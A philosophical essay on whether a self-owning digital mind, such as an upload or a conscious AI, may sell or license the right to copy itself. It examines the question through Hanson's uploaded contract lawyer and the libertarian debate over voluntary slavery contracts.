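# May a Self-Owning Mind Sell or License the Right to Copy Itself?

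## What would a mind sell when it sells the right to copy itself?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. It could be an AI system or an upload, which is a working software model of a particular human brain, made from a detailed scan. If such a mind owns itself, it apparently has an owner's usual rights over itself, including the right to sell. It also has something to sell that no human has ever had, which is the right to make a copy of it.

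The puzzle arises only if some digital minds are persons with moral rights, so this section assumes that some are. That assumption is contested but not eccentric. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some AIs with quite different architectures could be too. They add that it is not obvious whether present AIs are conscious.

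Everything that makes a digital mind the mind it is, its memories, habits and skills, is stored in the computer as information, such as the weights of a neural network or the connections of an emulated brain. This information is the mind's pattern. Anyone with the pattern and a suitable computer can start the mind again without stopping the first. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) explained that the two minds are identical at the moment of copying, then diverge as they live through different things. The earlier mind is the original and the later one is the copy, but both remember the same childhood. If the original is a person, the copy is presumably one as well. Bostrom and Shulman propose the principle that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however each came to exist.

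A likeness is not a copy in this sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation reproduces the causal workings of the writer's brain, and would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

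Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on human brains as proof of concept, with about one cubic millimetre of human cortex mapped down to individual synapses. Patrick Mineault pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (September 2026) that nobody has uploaded even a fly. Researchers on a new Stanford project to model the human brain plan to collect data for five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Copying AI models, however, is routine. A model has no legal say over its copying. The company that trained it decides how many copies run and where, unless it publishes the weights, in which case anyone with enough hardware can run their own.

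### What an owner can do with a right

Suppose, then, that a digital mind owns its pattern. One could dispute that too, but the difficulties about selling the pattern arise only if the mind owns it.

Owning something means holding several different kinds of right over it. The usual way of telling them apart goes back to the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who set it out in 1913. Applied to a mind and its pattern, it gives:

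- A claim. Other people have a duty not to copy the mind without its consent, and anyone who does so wrongs it.
- A liberty. The mind has no duty to refrain from copying itself.
- A power. The mind can change what other people may do. When it consents to a copy, an act that would have been a wrong stops being one.
- An immunity. Nobody else can make that change on the mind's behalf, so a stranger who signs a contract for copies of it has signed nothing.

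A seller exercises the power. A person can hold some of the four without the others, and in particular can hold a claim without the power to give it up. Philosophers call such a right inalienable, meaning that the holder can't end or transfer it by consenting. A mind could therefore own its pattern in most of the ways that matter, including full protection against theft, and still be unable to sell the right to copy it.

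If the mind has this power, it can use it more or less drastically. With a waiver, it gives up its claim against somebody who copies it. With a licence, it keeps the right but lets somebody (the licensee) copy it on set terms, such as the number of copies, their purpose and an end date. Copying outside those terms is as wrong as it was before. With an assignment, the mind transfers the right itself and no longer holds it.

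For a novelist, the choice between licensing a copyright and assigning it is largely about money and control of the book. For a digital mind, it can also affect survival. Hanson notes that uploads could keep backups in case of accident, and could travel long distances by sending their brain state down an ordinary communication line. Both involve copying. A mind that had assigned the whole right to copy its pattern would need the new owner's permission to back itself up, and perhaps to move to another machine when the old one wore out. Even if nobody interfered with it while it ran, it would depend on someone else for its survival. A copying licence does not have this effect, at least on the original, so it is a better test of whether a mind may sell copies of itself at all.

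### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson's 1994 essay describes a case that is almost a sale. An upload works as a contract lawyer, and someone else offers to pay to have her copied. To keep the problem simple, Hanson assumes that she is neutral about whether the world should contain more people like her. He also assumes that she keeps whatever only one person can have, such as a painting, a spouse or her job, and that the copy has to start without them.

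Hanson thinks an uploaded contract lawyer would plausibly agree to be copied if she decided that the copy would consider her own life worth living. The copy would be a trained contract lawyer from the start and could earn a contract lawyer's wages. If those wages, plus interest on the copy's starting wealth, cover some minimum standard of living, the original may conclude that the copy's life would be worth living. Hanson adds that the copy might even begin in debt for her own hardware if wages were high enough. He then considers how copying would affect the original, who may enjoy the company of people like herself but dislike competing with them for work. Once she has weighed the two, he argues, there will be some expected income at which she is willing to make copies. He concedes that many uploads, perhaps most, would reject this way of thinking.

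The lawyer sells nothing in this story. The outsider pays to make the copy, Hanson mentions no fee to the original, and her answer depends mainly on how the copy's life would go. In a version with a sale, the developer is a company with plenty of computers and a use for contract lawyers. It offers her $1 million for the right to make up to 1,000 copies of her, which comes to $1,000 a copy. She keeps her job, her spouse and her painting. The developer receives a file of her pattern as it was on the day she signed.

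The contract should limit the total number of copies ever run to 1,000, rather than the number running at once. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a world of uploads, or "ems" (short for emulations), Hanson (2016) expects most ems to be temporary copies who end after a short task, and many of those tasks to take about an hour of the copy's own time. If the contract allowed 1,000 copies at a time, a developer that ran each one for an hour at human speed and then replaced it with a new one would use 24,000 copies a day, or more than eight million a year. A copy should count toward the limit when somebody first runs it, because a stored file that never runs doesn't live a life.

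### Four things the developer might be buying

At minimum, the developer has bought permission to copy the lawyer. Starting up her pattern would have wronged her before she signed, and now it does not. She grants this permission entirely from rights she already held. It is also worth less than the price might suggest, because a copy who wakes up as a free person can turn the developer down and work for someone else. The developer can offer her work at the going rate, and Hanson thinks a large supply of standardised workers might have special advantages in a trade like contract law, especially for building a reputation. A firm could sensibly pay $1,000 per copy just for the chance to recruit them.

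The contract might also let the developer permit others to make copies. A second company could then make copies from the same file and permit a third to do so, so the limit of 1,000 would be effective only if it applied to all the companies' copies combined. The copies might want this power too, since each carries the pattern and may well think it is hers to license. Hanson saw that copies and originals could want different things here. He suggested that some families of copies might centralise the decision about how many of them to make, to keep up the price of their labour, and then no single copy would be free to make more.

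Neither of these determines who controls the running copies, including what work a copy does, how fast she runs, whom she can talk to and whether she can leave. An argument about early uploads on the economics site Econlib (2016) separates this control from the decision to copy. On that account, humans at first control both which brains they copy and the circumstances into which the copies emerge. The second kind of control makes slavery possible, and the argument is that self-interest would often favour slavery if neither morality nor law prevented it. Some of this control comes with the hardware, whatever the contract provides, because a person who can switch off the machine can stop the mind. A contract could add a right to use that control, and without that right, a developer that refuses to let a copy leave is holding her captive.

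The mind could also sell a claim on the copies' earnings. If each copy made $100,000 a year and owed the developer a tenth of it, a thousand copies would pay the developer $10 million a year, and it would recover its $1 million in about five weeks. (Hanson expects copying to push wages down, which would slow this.) A claim on earnings and control over the copies can be sold separately. A copy could choose her own employer and hours and still owe a tenth of her income, as a taxpayer does, while a developer that controlled its captive lawyers could still pay them in full.

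"The right to copy" might refer to one or more of these, and the lawyer's standing to grant them varies. Permission to copy and the power to permit more copying concern her pattern, which by assumption she owns. Control and earnings concern the copies, up to a thousand people who do not exist on the day she signs. She may have some authority over them, if only because each will remember signing. But owning the pattern does not imply that she owns the working hours of everyone who runs on it, and if she does not own those hours, it is unclear how she could sell them.

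Two contracts could both be called a "licence to copy" and have the same price, even if one lets the copies turn down a job offer when they wake and the other has them wake to a task on a machine they cannot leave, with the developer keeping part of their pay. Hanson's condition is that the copy would find her life worth living. This does not reliably separate the two contracts, because some people would find life worth living even under the second. In his example, the copy seems to be free, since she earns wages and lives on them. The example therefore lends some support to selling bare permission to copy, perhaps with a debt attached, but none to selling control over the copies, although a developer with $1 million to spend would probably ask for some control.

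### Uploads who let anyone copy them

Some uploads might not charge. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a few to let anyone copy and run them, but he expects most to fear what he calls mind-theft, which could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The lawyer's pattern includes everything her clients have told her in confidence, so one stray file would expose their secrets as well as hers. Bostrom and Shulman say that software piracy can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a digital mind. Hanson also expects uploads who can veto copies to feel a stronger ownership of their existence, and an upload who lets everyone copy her has given up that veto.

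If the lawyer waives her claim against everyone, she also gives up the price she could charge for permission. The developer pays her because copying her without permission would wrong her. After the waiver, anyone may copy her without paying for permission, so a company that still offers her $1 million must want something else in return.

A mind can open its pattern to everyone without waiving all control over it, though. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a work of fiction written as a software manual, LoadBear (2015) imagines an upload who lets anybody download and run him for free, on terms he compares to a software licence, a contract or an oath. He does this to survive, since having more backups makes it less likely that someone will delete the last one. His terms mainly concern how the copies are treated. Users may run him slowly, or pause him and store the file, but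 they may not torture him or cut him off from outside parties who could check on his treatment. They normally need the running copy's permission to edit his mind or to roll him back to an earlier state, which he regards as much the same as killing that copy. He accepts that a copy will owe something for the computing power that runs him, but the debt must be reasonable, and a copy with no fair chance of paying it off must go free.

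## Does owning yourself include the power to sell?

The argument that a digital mind may sell the right to copy itself is short:

1. The mind fully owns itself.
2. Its pattern is part of what it owns.
3. Anyone who fully owns a thing has the power to transfer it to others, or to license them to use it.
4. So the mind may sell or license the right to copy its pattern.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 2 is assumed, so only premise 3 and the word "fully" in premise 1 are in doubt. The argument also proves more than the contract lawyer needs. If she fully owns her whole self, then under premise 3 she may also sell her whole self and become someone's slave. Anyone who relies on premise 3 must therefore accept voluntary slavery or find a weaker premise that still permits the lawyer's contract.

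### Definitions that include a power to sell

"Full self-ownership" owes much of its current meaning to the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who rejected the idea in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995). He defined a full self-owner as someone who has every right over herself that a slaveholder has over a chattel slave. Since a slaveholder could rent out or sell a slave, a full self-owner on this definition can rent out or sell herself.

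Robert Nozick, the best-known libertarian philosopher, had already accepted that result, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. Cohen read Nozick as a believer in full self-ownership, but an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* entry points out that Nozick invokes self-ownership only once in the book. Nozick's remark about slavery gives no reason to think that owning something includes the power to sell it.

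The most careful definition comes from three defenders of the idea. Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka (2005), in *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, adopt Cohen's comparison and then list what full owners have:

- control over the use of the thing
- compensation from anyone who uses it without permission
- the right to enforce these rights
- the power to transfer them by sale, rental, gift or loan
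- immunity against losing any of them without consent

Full ownership is the strongest set of these rights that one person can hold while everyone else owns all other things just as fully. One set is stronger than another only if it contains all of the other's rights and more. Vallentyne and colleagues accept that full self-ownership allows people to sell themselves into permanent slavery. They expect many readers to find this highly implausible, and reply by asking to whom anyone could owe a duty not to do it.

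On this definition premise 3 is true, because the power to transfer is on the list. But then the argument depends on premise 1. Perhaps the lawyer's self-ownership includes everything on the list except the power to transfer. That would be a coherent position, because a person can have full control rights over a thing without any right to transfer them, as Vallentyne points out in *Left-Libertarianism as a Promising Form of Liberal Egalitarianism*. He thinks all libertarians are committed to full self-ownership, but according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, few if any of them support it. Premise 1 may therefore be a minority view even among the philosophers most sympathetic to it.

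### Block and Kinsella on selling what you own

Two American libertarians, the economist Walter Block and the patent lawyer Stephan Kinsella, have argued for years about whether owning something includes the power to sell it. Block's view goes back at least to a 1969 essay, in which he saw much merit in the saying "If you can't sell it, you don't really own it." He believes a legal system that refuses to enforce slavery contracts denies people part of their self-ownership.

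Kinsella (2022), in *Selling Does Not Imply Ownership, and Vice-Versa*, answers that owning something means having the right to exclude others from it. People can sell external things because they acquired them and can therefore give them up, rather than because they own them. He imagines someone in a tree who drops an apple at the right moment to choose which passerby catches it and becomes its next owner. Kinsella thinks every sale of a thing works this way, as an abandonment in somebody's favour. But nobody acquires her own body, because she would already need a body to acquire anything. She owns it because she controls it directly, and signing a contract doesn't end that control.

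Kinsella also thinks people can be paid for things they do not own. If he gives a barber a chicken for a haircut, the chicken changes owners, but the barber's labour does not. The barber gets the chicken on condition that he cuts Kinsella's hair. The lawyer could be paid in the same way. The developer's $1 million would become hers on condition that she handed over the file and did not object to the copying, and she would not have to transfer her right to her pattern.

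Kinsella also argues that what an owner permits depends on what she said most recently. A woman who has let a man kiss her after 49 dates can still refuse on the fiftieth. In the same way, someone who has promised to be a slave can change her mind. Block would say that she can't, because she signed a contract. Kinsella calls this circular because it assumes that a contract over one's own body can bind, which is what they disagree about.

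Block (2023), in *Rejoinder to Kinsella on Ownership and the Voluntary Slave Contract*, replies that people can sell their bodies because they own them, however they came to own them. He gives two examples to show that direct control does not settle ownership. A dog sold to a neighbour belongs to the neighbour even if it still obeys its old master. A hypnotist who seizes control of someone's body is a trespasser and does not become its owner. Block grants that nobody can transfer their will, but says that the slave sells the right to object when the master beats or kills him.

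He also describes two fathers whose sons will die without a cure that costs $50 million per child. A very rich man will pay if the fathers become his slaves. Under Kinsella's rule the rich man has no reason to buy, and the sons die. Kinsella had already heard this case and answered that wishing for a power does not give anyone the power. That is correct, but the case shows that the power could be worth having, and anyone defending a theory that leaves it out has to explain why.

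The dog example does little to weaken Kinsella's position, because the dog was acquired and, on his account, can therefore be given up. The hypnotist is a better example because it shows that control can pass to another person without a change in ownership. Neither example shows that ownership includes a power to sell. In most countries people may give away a kidney but may not sell one, and this doesn't entitle a stranger to take their kidneys. Block would say that such people are, to that extent, less than full owners, but this only reflects how he uses the word "full". It doesn't establish which powers a person has over her kidneys or her pattern.

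Both men would reject premise 2, because they agree that nobody can own information. If we grant the premise anyway, it is unclear what Kinsella's theory implies about the lawyer's pattern. She did not acquire it as she might acquire an apple, since it has been part of her from the start, but she does not control it as she controls her actions either. Once the developer has a file of it, the file stays as it is whatever she wants. Kinsella says people cannot sell their bodies because no contract ends their direct control of their bodies, and that reason does not extend to a file on someone else's computer.

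### Whether "full" has a definite meaning

In *Left-Libertarianism*, the law professor Barbara Fried (2004) argues that the dispute was bound to go this way because the word "ownership" does not settle which rights an owner has. Her example is Tara, the plantation in *Gone with the Wind*. One person could remain its nominal owner while others held the rights to live there, farm it, mine it, cross it and inherit it. Each right given to one person limits what others may do, so somebody has to decide who gets which rights, and Fried thinks that calling someone the owner does not make that decision. She points out that believers in self-ownership disagree about whether it includes a right to sell oneself into slavery. Hillel Steiner holds that it does, and James Grunebaum holds that it doesn't.

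Some of Fried's examples are close to copying a mind. One is whether someone who imitates your voice in a commercial and passes himself off as you has interfered with your control of your body. In another, nobody had the right to force Herman Melville to write *Moby Dick* or to take the paper he wrote it on, but that does not settle whether other people could publish the novel or write a sequel without asking him. Assuming that the lawyer owns her pattern answers the question about plain copying, but not whether she could object to a mind made from her file and then edited until it was only half like her.

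Vallentyne and colleagues wrote their definition in reply to Fried, and they concede part of her case. Strong rights to compensation for victims weaken wrongdoers' rights over their own property, so no single arrangement gives everyone the most of both. They argue that rights of control do not conflict in this way. Owning a hammer means that I need nobody's permission to use the hammer itself, but it does not include permission to use your car, so my right to use the hammer is compatible with your right that nobody smash your car. Full control therefore has a definite content, at least for people who have not trespassed on anyone else's property. Fried's *Left-libertarianism, once more* (2005) restated the charge that self-ownership is indeterminate.

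The reply works for control, but premise 3 is about the power to transfer. Vallentyne and colleagues say in a footnote that full ownership definitely includes this power, but they omit the argument for brevity. Vallentyne (2012), in *Left-Libertarianism*, reasons that strengthening one person's power to transfer does not weaken anyone else's ownership. However, strengthening that power can weaken the person's own ownership.

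The lawyer might own her pattern in one of two ways. In the first, she can transfer her rights to anyone, and she is immune only to losing them without her consent. In the second, she cannot transfer them, and nothing that anyone does, herself included, can take them away. Each includes something the other lacks, the power to transfer in the first and full protection against loss in the second, so by the test above neither is stronger. Nobody can have both the greatest possible power to transfer a right and the greatest possible immunity to losing it. The definition avoids this conflict by listing only immunity to loss without consent, and so favours the seller from the outset.

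A defender of full ownership could say that the extra protection is not real, because immunities protect people from each other, and a person who is "immune" to her own decisions lacks a power. This is partly right, but a sale takes two parties. If the lawyer can assign her rights, the developer can acquire them, and it has a reason to press her to sell when she is behind on her hardware bills. It has no such reason if her signature can't transfer them. Some people would gladly give up the power to sell for security from that pressure.

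The conflict is easier to see over time. If the lawyer assigns the whole right to copy her pattern on Monday, she uses her power to the full but has none left on Tuesday, even if she wants a backup. If she can instead cancel any grant whenever she likes, she keeps the same control every day but can never give the developer a permission it can count on. Constitutional lawyers recognize the same problem in parliaments. If a parliament can bind its successors, it may leave them with less power than it had, but if it can't, its own power is incomplete.

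Vallentyne's answer depends on what justice should protect. If it should protect people's having autonomy, self-sale is a problem because it leaves the seller with none. If it should protect their exercise of autonomy, a well-informed decision to sell oneself deserves respect, and he compares it to a decision to end one's life. He prefers the second view. Either way, the answer rests on a judgement about the value of autonomy and not on the meaning of "full", so Fried's objection succeeds for the power to transfer. This is also a problem for anyone who wanted self-ownership as a starting point because, as the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, a principle that needs some deeper value to settle its conflicts no longer looks like a foundation.

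### Why a licence needs less

The lawyer can do without the disputed power. Vallentyne counts a power to authorise other people's use of a thing as part of controlling it, and lists the power to transfer rights separately. A farmer who lets hikers cross her field uses the first power, and if she sells the field she uses the second. Since a copying licence uses only the first, a weaker premise will do:

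- Anyone who has full control of a thing may license others to use it.

If this replaces premise 3, premise 1 can be weaker too, because the mind needs only full control of itself, not full ownership. The weaker premise is much harder to reject. Most people already believe that consent can turn what would be an assault into a boxing match, and that belief doesn't commit them to accepting voluntary slavery.

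If you have full power to authorise a use, nobody else's permission is necessary. Vallentyne imagines a rule under which others may kiss you only if everyone consents. You could refuse any kiss, but you could not allow one on your own. If the law required a public board to approve every copy, the lawyer could likewise veto copying but would lack the full power to permit it. The weaker premise might fail under this definition, because her permission is enough only if nobody else has a claim about how the developer uses her pattern, and the copies may have one.

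In Block's description, a slave sells his right to object to being beaten or killed, so his master may kill him at any time. The lawyer gives up her right to object to one developer copying her up to 1,000 times. She still owns her pattern and goes back to her job and her spouse, and the developer gains no say over her working day.

One might still object that she has given something up for good if she can never withdraw the licence. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes some libertarians who hold that people can waive their rights over themselves but cannot permanently alienate them. A licence she could cancel would satisfy them. Suppose the developer has started 200 of the 1,000 copies when she changes her mind. Her decision can't undo those, but if Kinsella is right that the latest consent counts, the developer may not start the other 800.

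The developer would want some protection against this, and Kinsella's theory of contract could provide it. Kinsella regards a contract as a set of conditional transfers of property. For example, a host might pay a singer $1,000 if she sings at his party, and the singer might owe him $500 if she doesn't. The lawyer's licence could require her, if she withdraws consent, to return $1,000 for every copy the developer has not yet started, or $800,000 in this case. The developer would get back what it paid for those copies, and nobody would have to enforce the withdrawn consent.

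Even a sound argument for licensing would not show that the lawyer may keep the fee. In *Self-Ownership and the Limits of Libertarianism*, Taylor (2005) argues that the power to transfer something does not imply a right to the price. In his example, Betty owes Andy $10 for an hour's work, and a warlord steals $2 from her as she is paying Andy. The warlord has interfered with Betty's power to transfer her money, but not with Andy's power to transfer his labour. If the same holds for permissions, a government could tax the developer's payment without interfering with the lawyer's power over her pattern. Her right to the $1 million depends on the further premise that the developer has a right to spend its own money as it wishes. That premise is contested, since most governments tax payments of this kind.

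A licence can also contain promises that make it almost as drastic as an assignment. Taylor notes that an owner who has only the right to exclude others can come close to transferring her property by promising to exclude whomever the buyer tells her to. Strictly speaking, she is still the owner, because other people still owe it to her to keep out. The lawyer could similarly promise to allow only copies that the developer approves. If that promise covered her own backups, she would need the developer's permission to make one, even though she had not assigned anything.

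## Do the arguments against selling oneself into slavery rule out a copying licence?

The lawyer doesn't need the power to sell herself in order to license her pattern, but the licence might still be invalid for the same reason that a slavery contract is. Philosophers disagree about what that reason is. It could be that the seller loses her freedom, that nobody can transfer their will to someone else, or that nobody may treat a person as property, and each reason has different implications for the developer's deal. The developer might want permission to copy her, the power to permit further copying, control over the running copies, or a share of what they earn. An argument could rule out one of these terms without ruling out the others.

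### Mill on giving up freedom

The best-known argument is John Stuart Mill's. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill observed that a contract to sell oneself as a slave was void in Britain and in most other countries he considered civilised. But *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, by the philosopher David Ellerman (2024), records that Louisiana passed a law in 1859 letting free black people choose a master and become slaves for life, and that at least six American states had such laws before the Civil War.

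Mill thought we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty. If someone chooses a way of life and stays in it, that is evidence that she finds it desirable, or at least bearable. A slave's staying is no such evidence, because she cannot leave. A person who sells herself gives up all use of her freedom after that one act, which defeats the purpose of letting her choose. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free".

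One reply is that people may give up their freedom permanently in other ways. Block (2003), in *Toward a Libertarian Theory of Inalienability*, argues that it is a contradiction to legalise suicide but not voluntary slavery, since a person who kills herself also gives up her liberty. Mill's defenders can answer that a slavery contract, unlike suicide, needs enforcement. The contract matters only when the slave wants to leave, and then courts and police must act against her while she objects. This is a better reason for refusing to enforce the contract than the paradox about being free not to be free.

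Mill also saw that his reasons apply well beyond slavery, and that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept some limits on their freedom. So it matters how much freedom an agreement takes away. Permission to copy takes little from the lawyer, since her daily life goes on as before. A power to permit further copying takes somewhat more, because she may lose track of who has the file, but she still controls her own life.

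Mill's view rules out selling control over the copies, whether they are new people or the same person as the lawyer who signed. If they are new people, the lawyer is giving up their freedom. Mill separately argued that people should be free to do as they like in their own concerns, but not in someone else's on the pretext that these are their own. His main example was fathers, since public opinion treated a man's children almost as if they were literally parts of him. The lawyer has a better excuse than those fathers, because each copy remembers being her, but the principle still applies. If a copy is instead the same person who signed, a possibility the next section considers, then the lawyer has sold her own future freedom, and Mill's argument against slavery applies directly.

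Mill's view of the earnings is more permissive. He thought agreements about "money or money's worth" were perhaps the only ones that people should never be free to withdraw from. A copy who agreed to pay the developer a tenth of her income would have made such an agreement. But a copy who had agreed to nothing would owe nothing, and again the lawyer cannot treat the copy's affairs as her own.

Two other remarks by Mill are relevant to how many copies she may license. He noted that some agreements, such as marriage, bring third parties into existence, and that both sides then have obligations to them. He also thought that in an overcrowded country, having more than a very few children was a serious offence against everyone who lived by wages, because the extra workers would compete with them. A thousand new contract lawyers could compete with the existing ones in the same way. These remarks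 don't depend on comparing the licence to slavery, and they wouldn't forbid licensing a few copies.

### Whether a will can change hands

The economist Murray Rothbard argued that a person who tries to sell herself transfers nothing. Mises Daily's *Property Rights and the Theory of Contracts* reprints the chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* in which he made the case:

1. Courts should enforce a contract only when breaking it amounts to stealing the other side's property.
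2. Property can pass from one person to another only if the first can in fact give up control of it, as people do with shoes, houses and money.
3. Nobody can give up control of her own will and body in this way.
4. So a promise of lifelong obedience transfers no property, and courts should not enforce it.

Rothbard imagines that Smith promises to obey the Jones Corporation for life. Smith may go on obeying for as long as he likes. If he quits, the company may not force him back to work or make him pay for the years of service it expected. But if it paid him $1,000,000 in advance, he must return the money with interest, because money can be transferred and the company gave it to him on a condition he has not met.

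The legal scholar Randy Barnett takes a similar view in *Contract Remedies and Inalienable Rights* (1986). In a passage that Block quotes, Barnett argues that people cannot transfer a right to control something if they cannot transfer the control itself. A slave can still resist after signing the contract, and Barnett infers that the slave must still have the right to resist.

Block holds that a slave sells only the right to object to force, and he thinks all this misdescribes what a master buys. A slaveholder in Alabama in 1835 acquired the privilege of using force against the slave without being penalized for assault or kidnapping, not the slave's will or cheerful obedience. Block adds that rights do not depend on abilities, since a sleeping woman cannot resist an attacker but has the same rights as when she is awake. He also notes that Rothbard calls it fortunate that present law agrees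 with Rothbard's own view. Nobody would call it fortunate that courts refuse to enforce sales of square circles, so a slave sale cannot be impossible in that sense.

Kinsella rejects slavery contracts but agrees with Block that this argument fails. *A Libertarian Theory of Contract* points out that people own animals, which still control their own movements, and that prisons hold criminals, who still have wills of their own. Kinsella's own objection is moral. Kinsella (2026) holds that one person can own another, but that nobody can justify doing so unless the person owned has committed aggression. In his view, someone who promises to be a slave and then changes his mind has not committed aggression, because he has only spoken words.

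The Russian philosopher Maxim Doliner argues in *Voluntary slavery in libertarianism* (2025) that Rothbard's position is inconsistent. If people fully own themselves, as Rothbard believed, Doliner thinks they may sell themselves as they would a house. Someone who has sold a house cannot make the buyer sell it back at any price, so a slave who finds the money to repay his price has no right to leave. Rothbard's rule that Smith may go if he returns the $1,000,000 therefore assumes that Smith never sold himself, which is what Rothbard was trying to prove. Doliner proposes that people own themselves only partially, without the right to give up their rights. The lawyer could still license copies under this view.

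Block, Kinsella and Doliner make the stronger argument here. A will cannot be transferred, but a master does not need the slave's will, so the impossibility of transferring it does not show that slavery contracts are void. Even if Rothbard were right, his argument would not invalidate permission to copy. The developer can hold a file of the lawyer's pattern and start it even if she has changed her mind, so by Rothbard's test the pattern is more like a pair of shoes than like a will. Unlike shoes, the pattern stays with her after she hands it over. Nobody else can have sole control of it while she runs on it, so the test might prevent her from assigning it outright, but a licence does not require sole control.

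The power to permit further copying passes the same test, since the developer can send the file to a second company. But Block relies on John Locke's principle that nobody can transfer more power than he holds, and under that principle a developer with permission for 1,000 copies cannot authorise the 1,001st.

Control is different, because a stored pattern makes no decisions, and when somebody starts it, the copy acts on its own will. The lawyer has no more control over that will than over her sister's. Barnett remarks in a footnote that whoever buys a horse gets no more control over it than the seller had. Since the lawyer has no control over the copies, she cannot sell it to anyone else.

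Block's success against Rothbard does not help the developer either. Each copy would have her own right to object to force, which the lawyer could not sell for her. Block insists that people may sell only what they own, so a master cannot order his slave to attack a stranger, because the slave never had a right to do that and could not have sold it. Likewise, the lawyer never had a right to hold a thousand other people captive. So even a philosopher who would enforce slavery contracts has no grounds for giving the developer control of the copies, unless each copy counts as the person who signed.

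The copies' earnings raise a similar difficulty. In Kinsella's theory of contract, someone who promises to pay next year makes a transfer that takes effect only if he owns the money then. The lawyer will never own her copies' wages, so her promise of a tenth of them transfers nothing. A copy could make the promise herself after she wakes, and she might be able to promise much more than a tenth. Kinsella once conceded in an interview that a person might sign over everything he will ever come to own, though he has since suggested that there may be limits to this. He also stresses that the creditor still may not touch the debtor's body or seize what other people lend her. A charity could therefore feed and house such a debtor, and if she were a copy, it could presumably also run her on its own computers.

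### Ellerman on responsibility

Ellerman thinks arguments about consent miss what is wrong with slavery. His example is a hit man, who can obey his employer but cannot become his employer's tool, even for an afternoon. If he could, only the employer would be guilty of the murder. The law convicts both of them because both knowingly took part.

The same is true of a slave. A slavery contract gives her the legal position of a thing, but nothing she does can make her one, so she cannot carry out the contract. Ellerman finds this contradiction in the slave law of the American South, which treated slaves as things in civil matters and as persons when they committed crimes. He also finds it in coverture, the old form of marriage that merged a wife's legal existence with her husband's and so treated a competent adult as incompetent. Democracies abolished coverture altogether, even for brides who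 could prove they were willing, and Ellerman takes this as a sign that consent was never the issue.

Block gives two answers. The first is that a slavery contract could cover only the use of force and leave responsibility with the slave. The second is that the hit man could sell his responsibility by getting a mob boss to agree to bear the penalty. The second answer is weak, as Block partly admits when he notes that he is really discussing legal responsibility, that the arrangement is a sort of insurance, and that the hit man must bear the penalty himself if the boss runs away. The first answer is better. Kinsella also denies that owning something makes the owner responsible for what it does, and if he is right, a slave could be somebody's property and still be fully responsible for her crimes.

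Ellerman's argument also has a gap. The law often assigns a status that does not match the facts, as when it treats a company as a person, yet nobody concludes that every contract with a company is void. A mismatch between law and fact is therefore not enough to void a contract. Ellerman also needs the premise that the law must never treat a person as less than a person. Most people would accept that premise, but it is a moral claim, not a claim about what anyone is able to do.

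Ellerman thinks his argument also invalidates ordinary employment, because an employee is as responsible for what she does at work as a slave is for what she does all her life. Most opponents of slavery would not want to go that far. In 1982 he published a mock defence of slavery contracts under the name J. Philmore, to show how poor the usual objections to them were and to push liberals towards his own. Ellerman (1995) recalls in *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* that most of the referees did not realise it was ironic, and a later article in the same journal agreed with it. If he is right about employment, the developer could not validly hire even a free copy, but nobody could validly hire the original either, so this gives no reason to object to copying in particular.

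The objection that slavery requires pretending a person is a thing does not rule out permission to copy. The lawyer can do everything the licence requires of her by handing over a file and not objecting when the developer runs it, and neither involves that pretence. The objection does apply if the developer claims control over the copies. Suppose it orders a copy to draft a contract that will cheat a group of pensioners, and the copy knowingly does so. A court would rightly hold the copy responsible, along with the manager who gave the order. If the copy is a person who can be held responsible for her work, she can hardly be the developer's equipment while she does it.

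Owing the developer a share of her earnings is compatible with Ellerman's argument if it is only a debt, since people can hand over money. It becomes objectionable if the developer can make her work to pay it.

### If the developer can edit the copy

Rothbard and Ellerman both rely on the premise that nobody can hand over her will or stop being a responsible person. For humans that is very nearly true. Barnett makes an exception for mind-altering drugs, brainwashing and psychosurgery, and Ellerman for an imaginary chip that lets someone else operate a person's body at the flip of a switch. For a digital mind, the exception could become routine, because a developer that has her file and understands it well enough could edit it.

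Barnett argues that a human's promise to undergo such a procedure is not binding, because the patient keeps the right to refuse the operation. If she went through with it anyway, she might have committed a nonfatal kind of suicide, which he calls "zombicide", and her master would become her guardian, legally responsible for her. But the developer can edit the file before running it, when there is no patient who could refuse.

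Whether these arguments apply to an edited copy depends on the edit. If it removes every capacity to make decisions, no will remains for anyone to control. The software may no longer be a person, although it might still be able to suffer, which would be a reason to protect it. A more likely product is a lawyer who has all her skills and a strong wish to please the developer. She still makes decisions, is responsible for them, and may one day want to leave. If she does, the arguments about the will and responsibility count against holding her to any contract, as they would for an unedited copy. But they give no reason not to create her. Whether creating her wrongs her is a harder problem, because she would not have existed without the edit.

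### Kant, Hegel and Layman

Immanuel Kant's objection, which does not depend on what is impossible, is that people have rights they could not give up even if they wanted to, and that no legal act, their own or anyone else's, can end their rights in themselves. Ellerman connects this with Kant's best-known principle, that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. Unlike a person's value, a thing's value depends on what it is useful for, so someone who sells herself treats herself as a thing.

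The principle against treating a person merely as a means covers oneself and other people alike, so it suits copies unusually well. A developer that holds a copy of the lawyer on a machine and uses her for work treats her merely as a means, whether the copy is the lawyer or somebody new. The principle also counts against a developer that edits a person to make her easier to use, where the arguments from impossibility fail.

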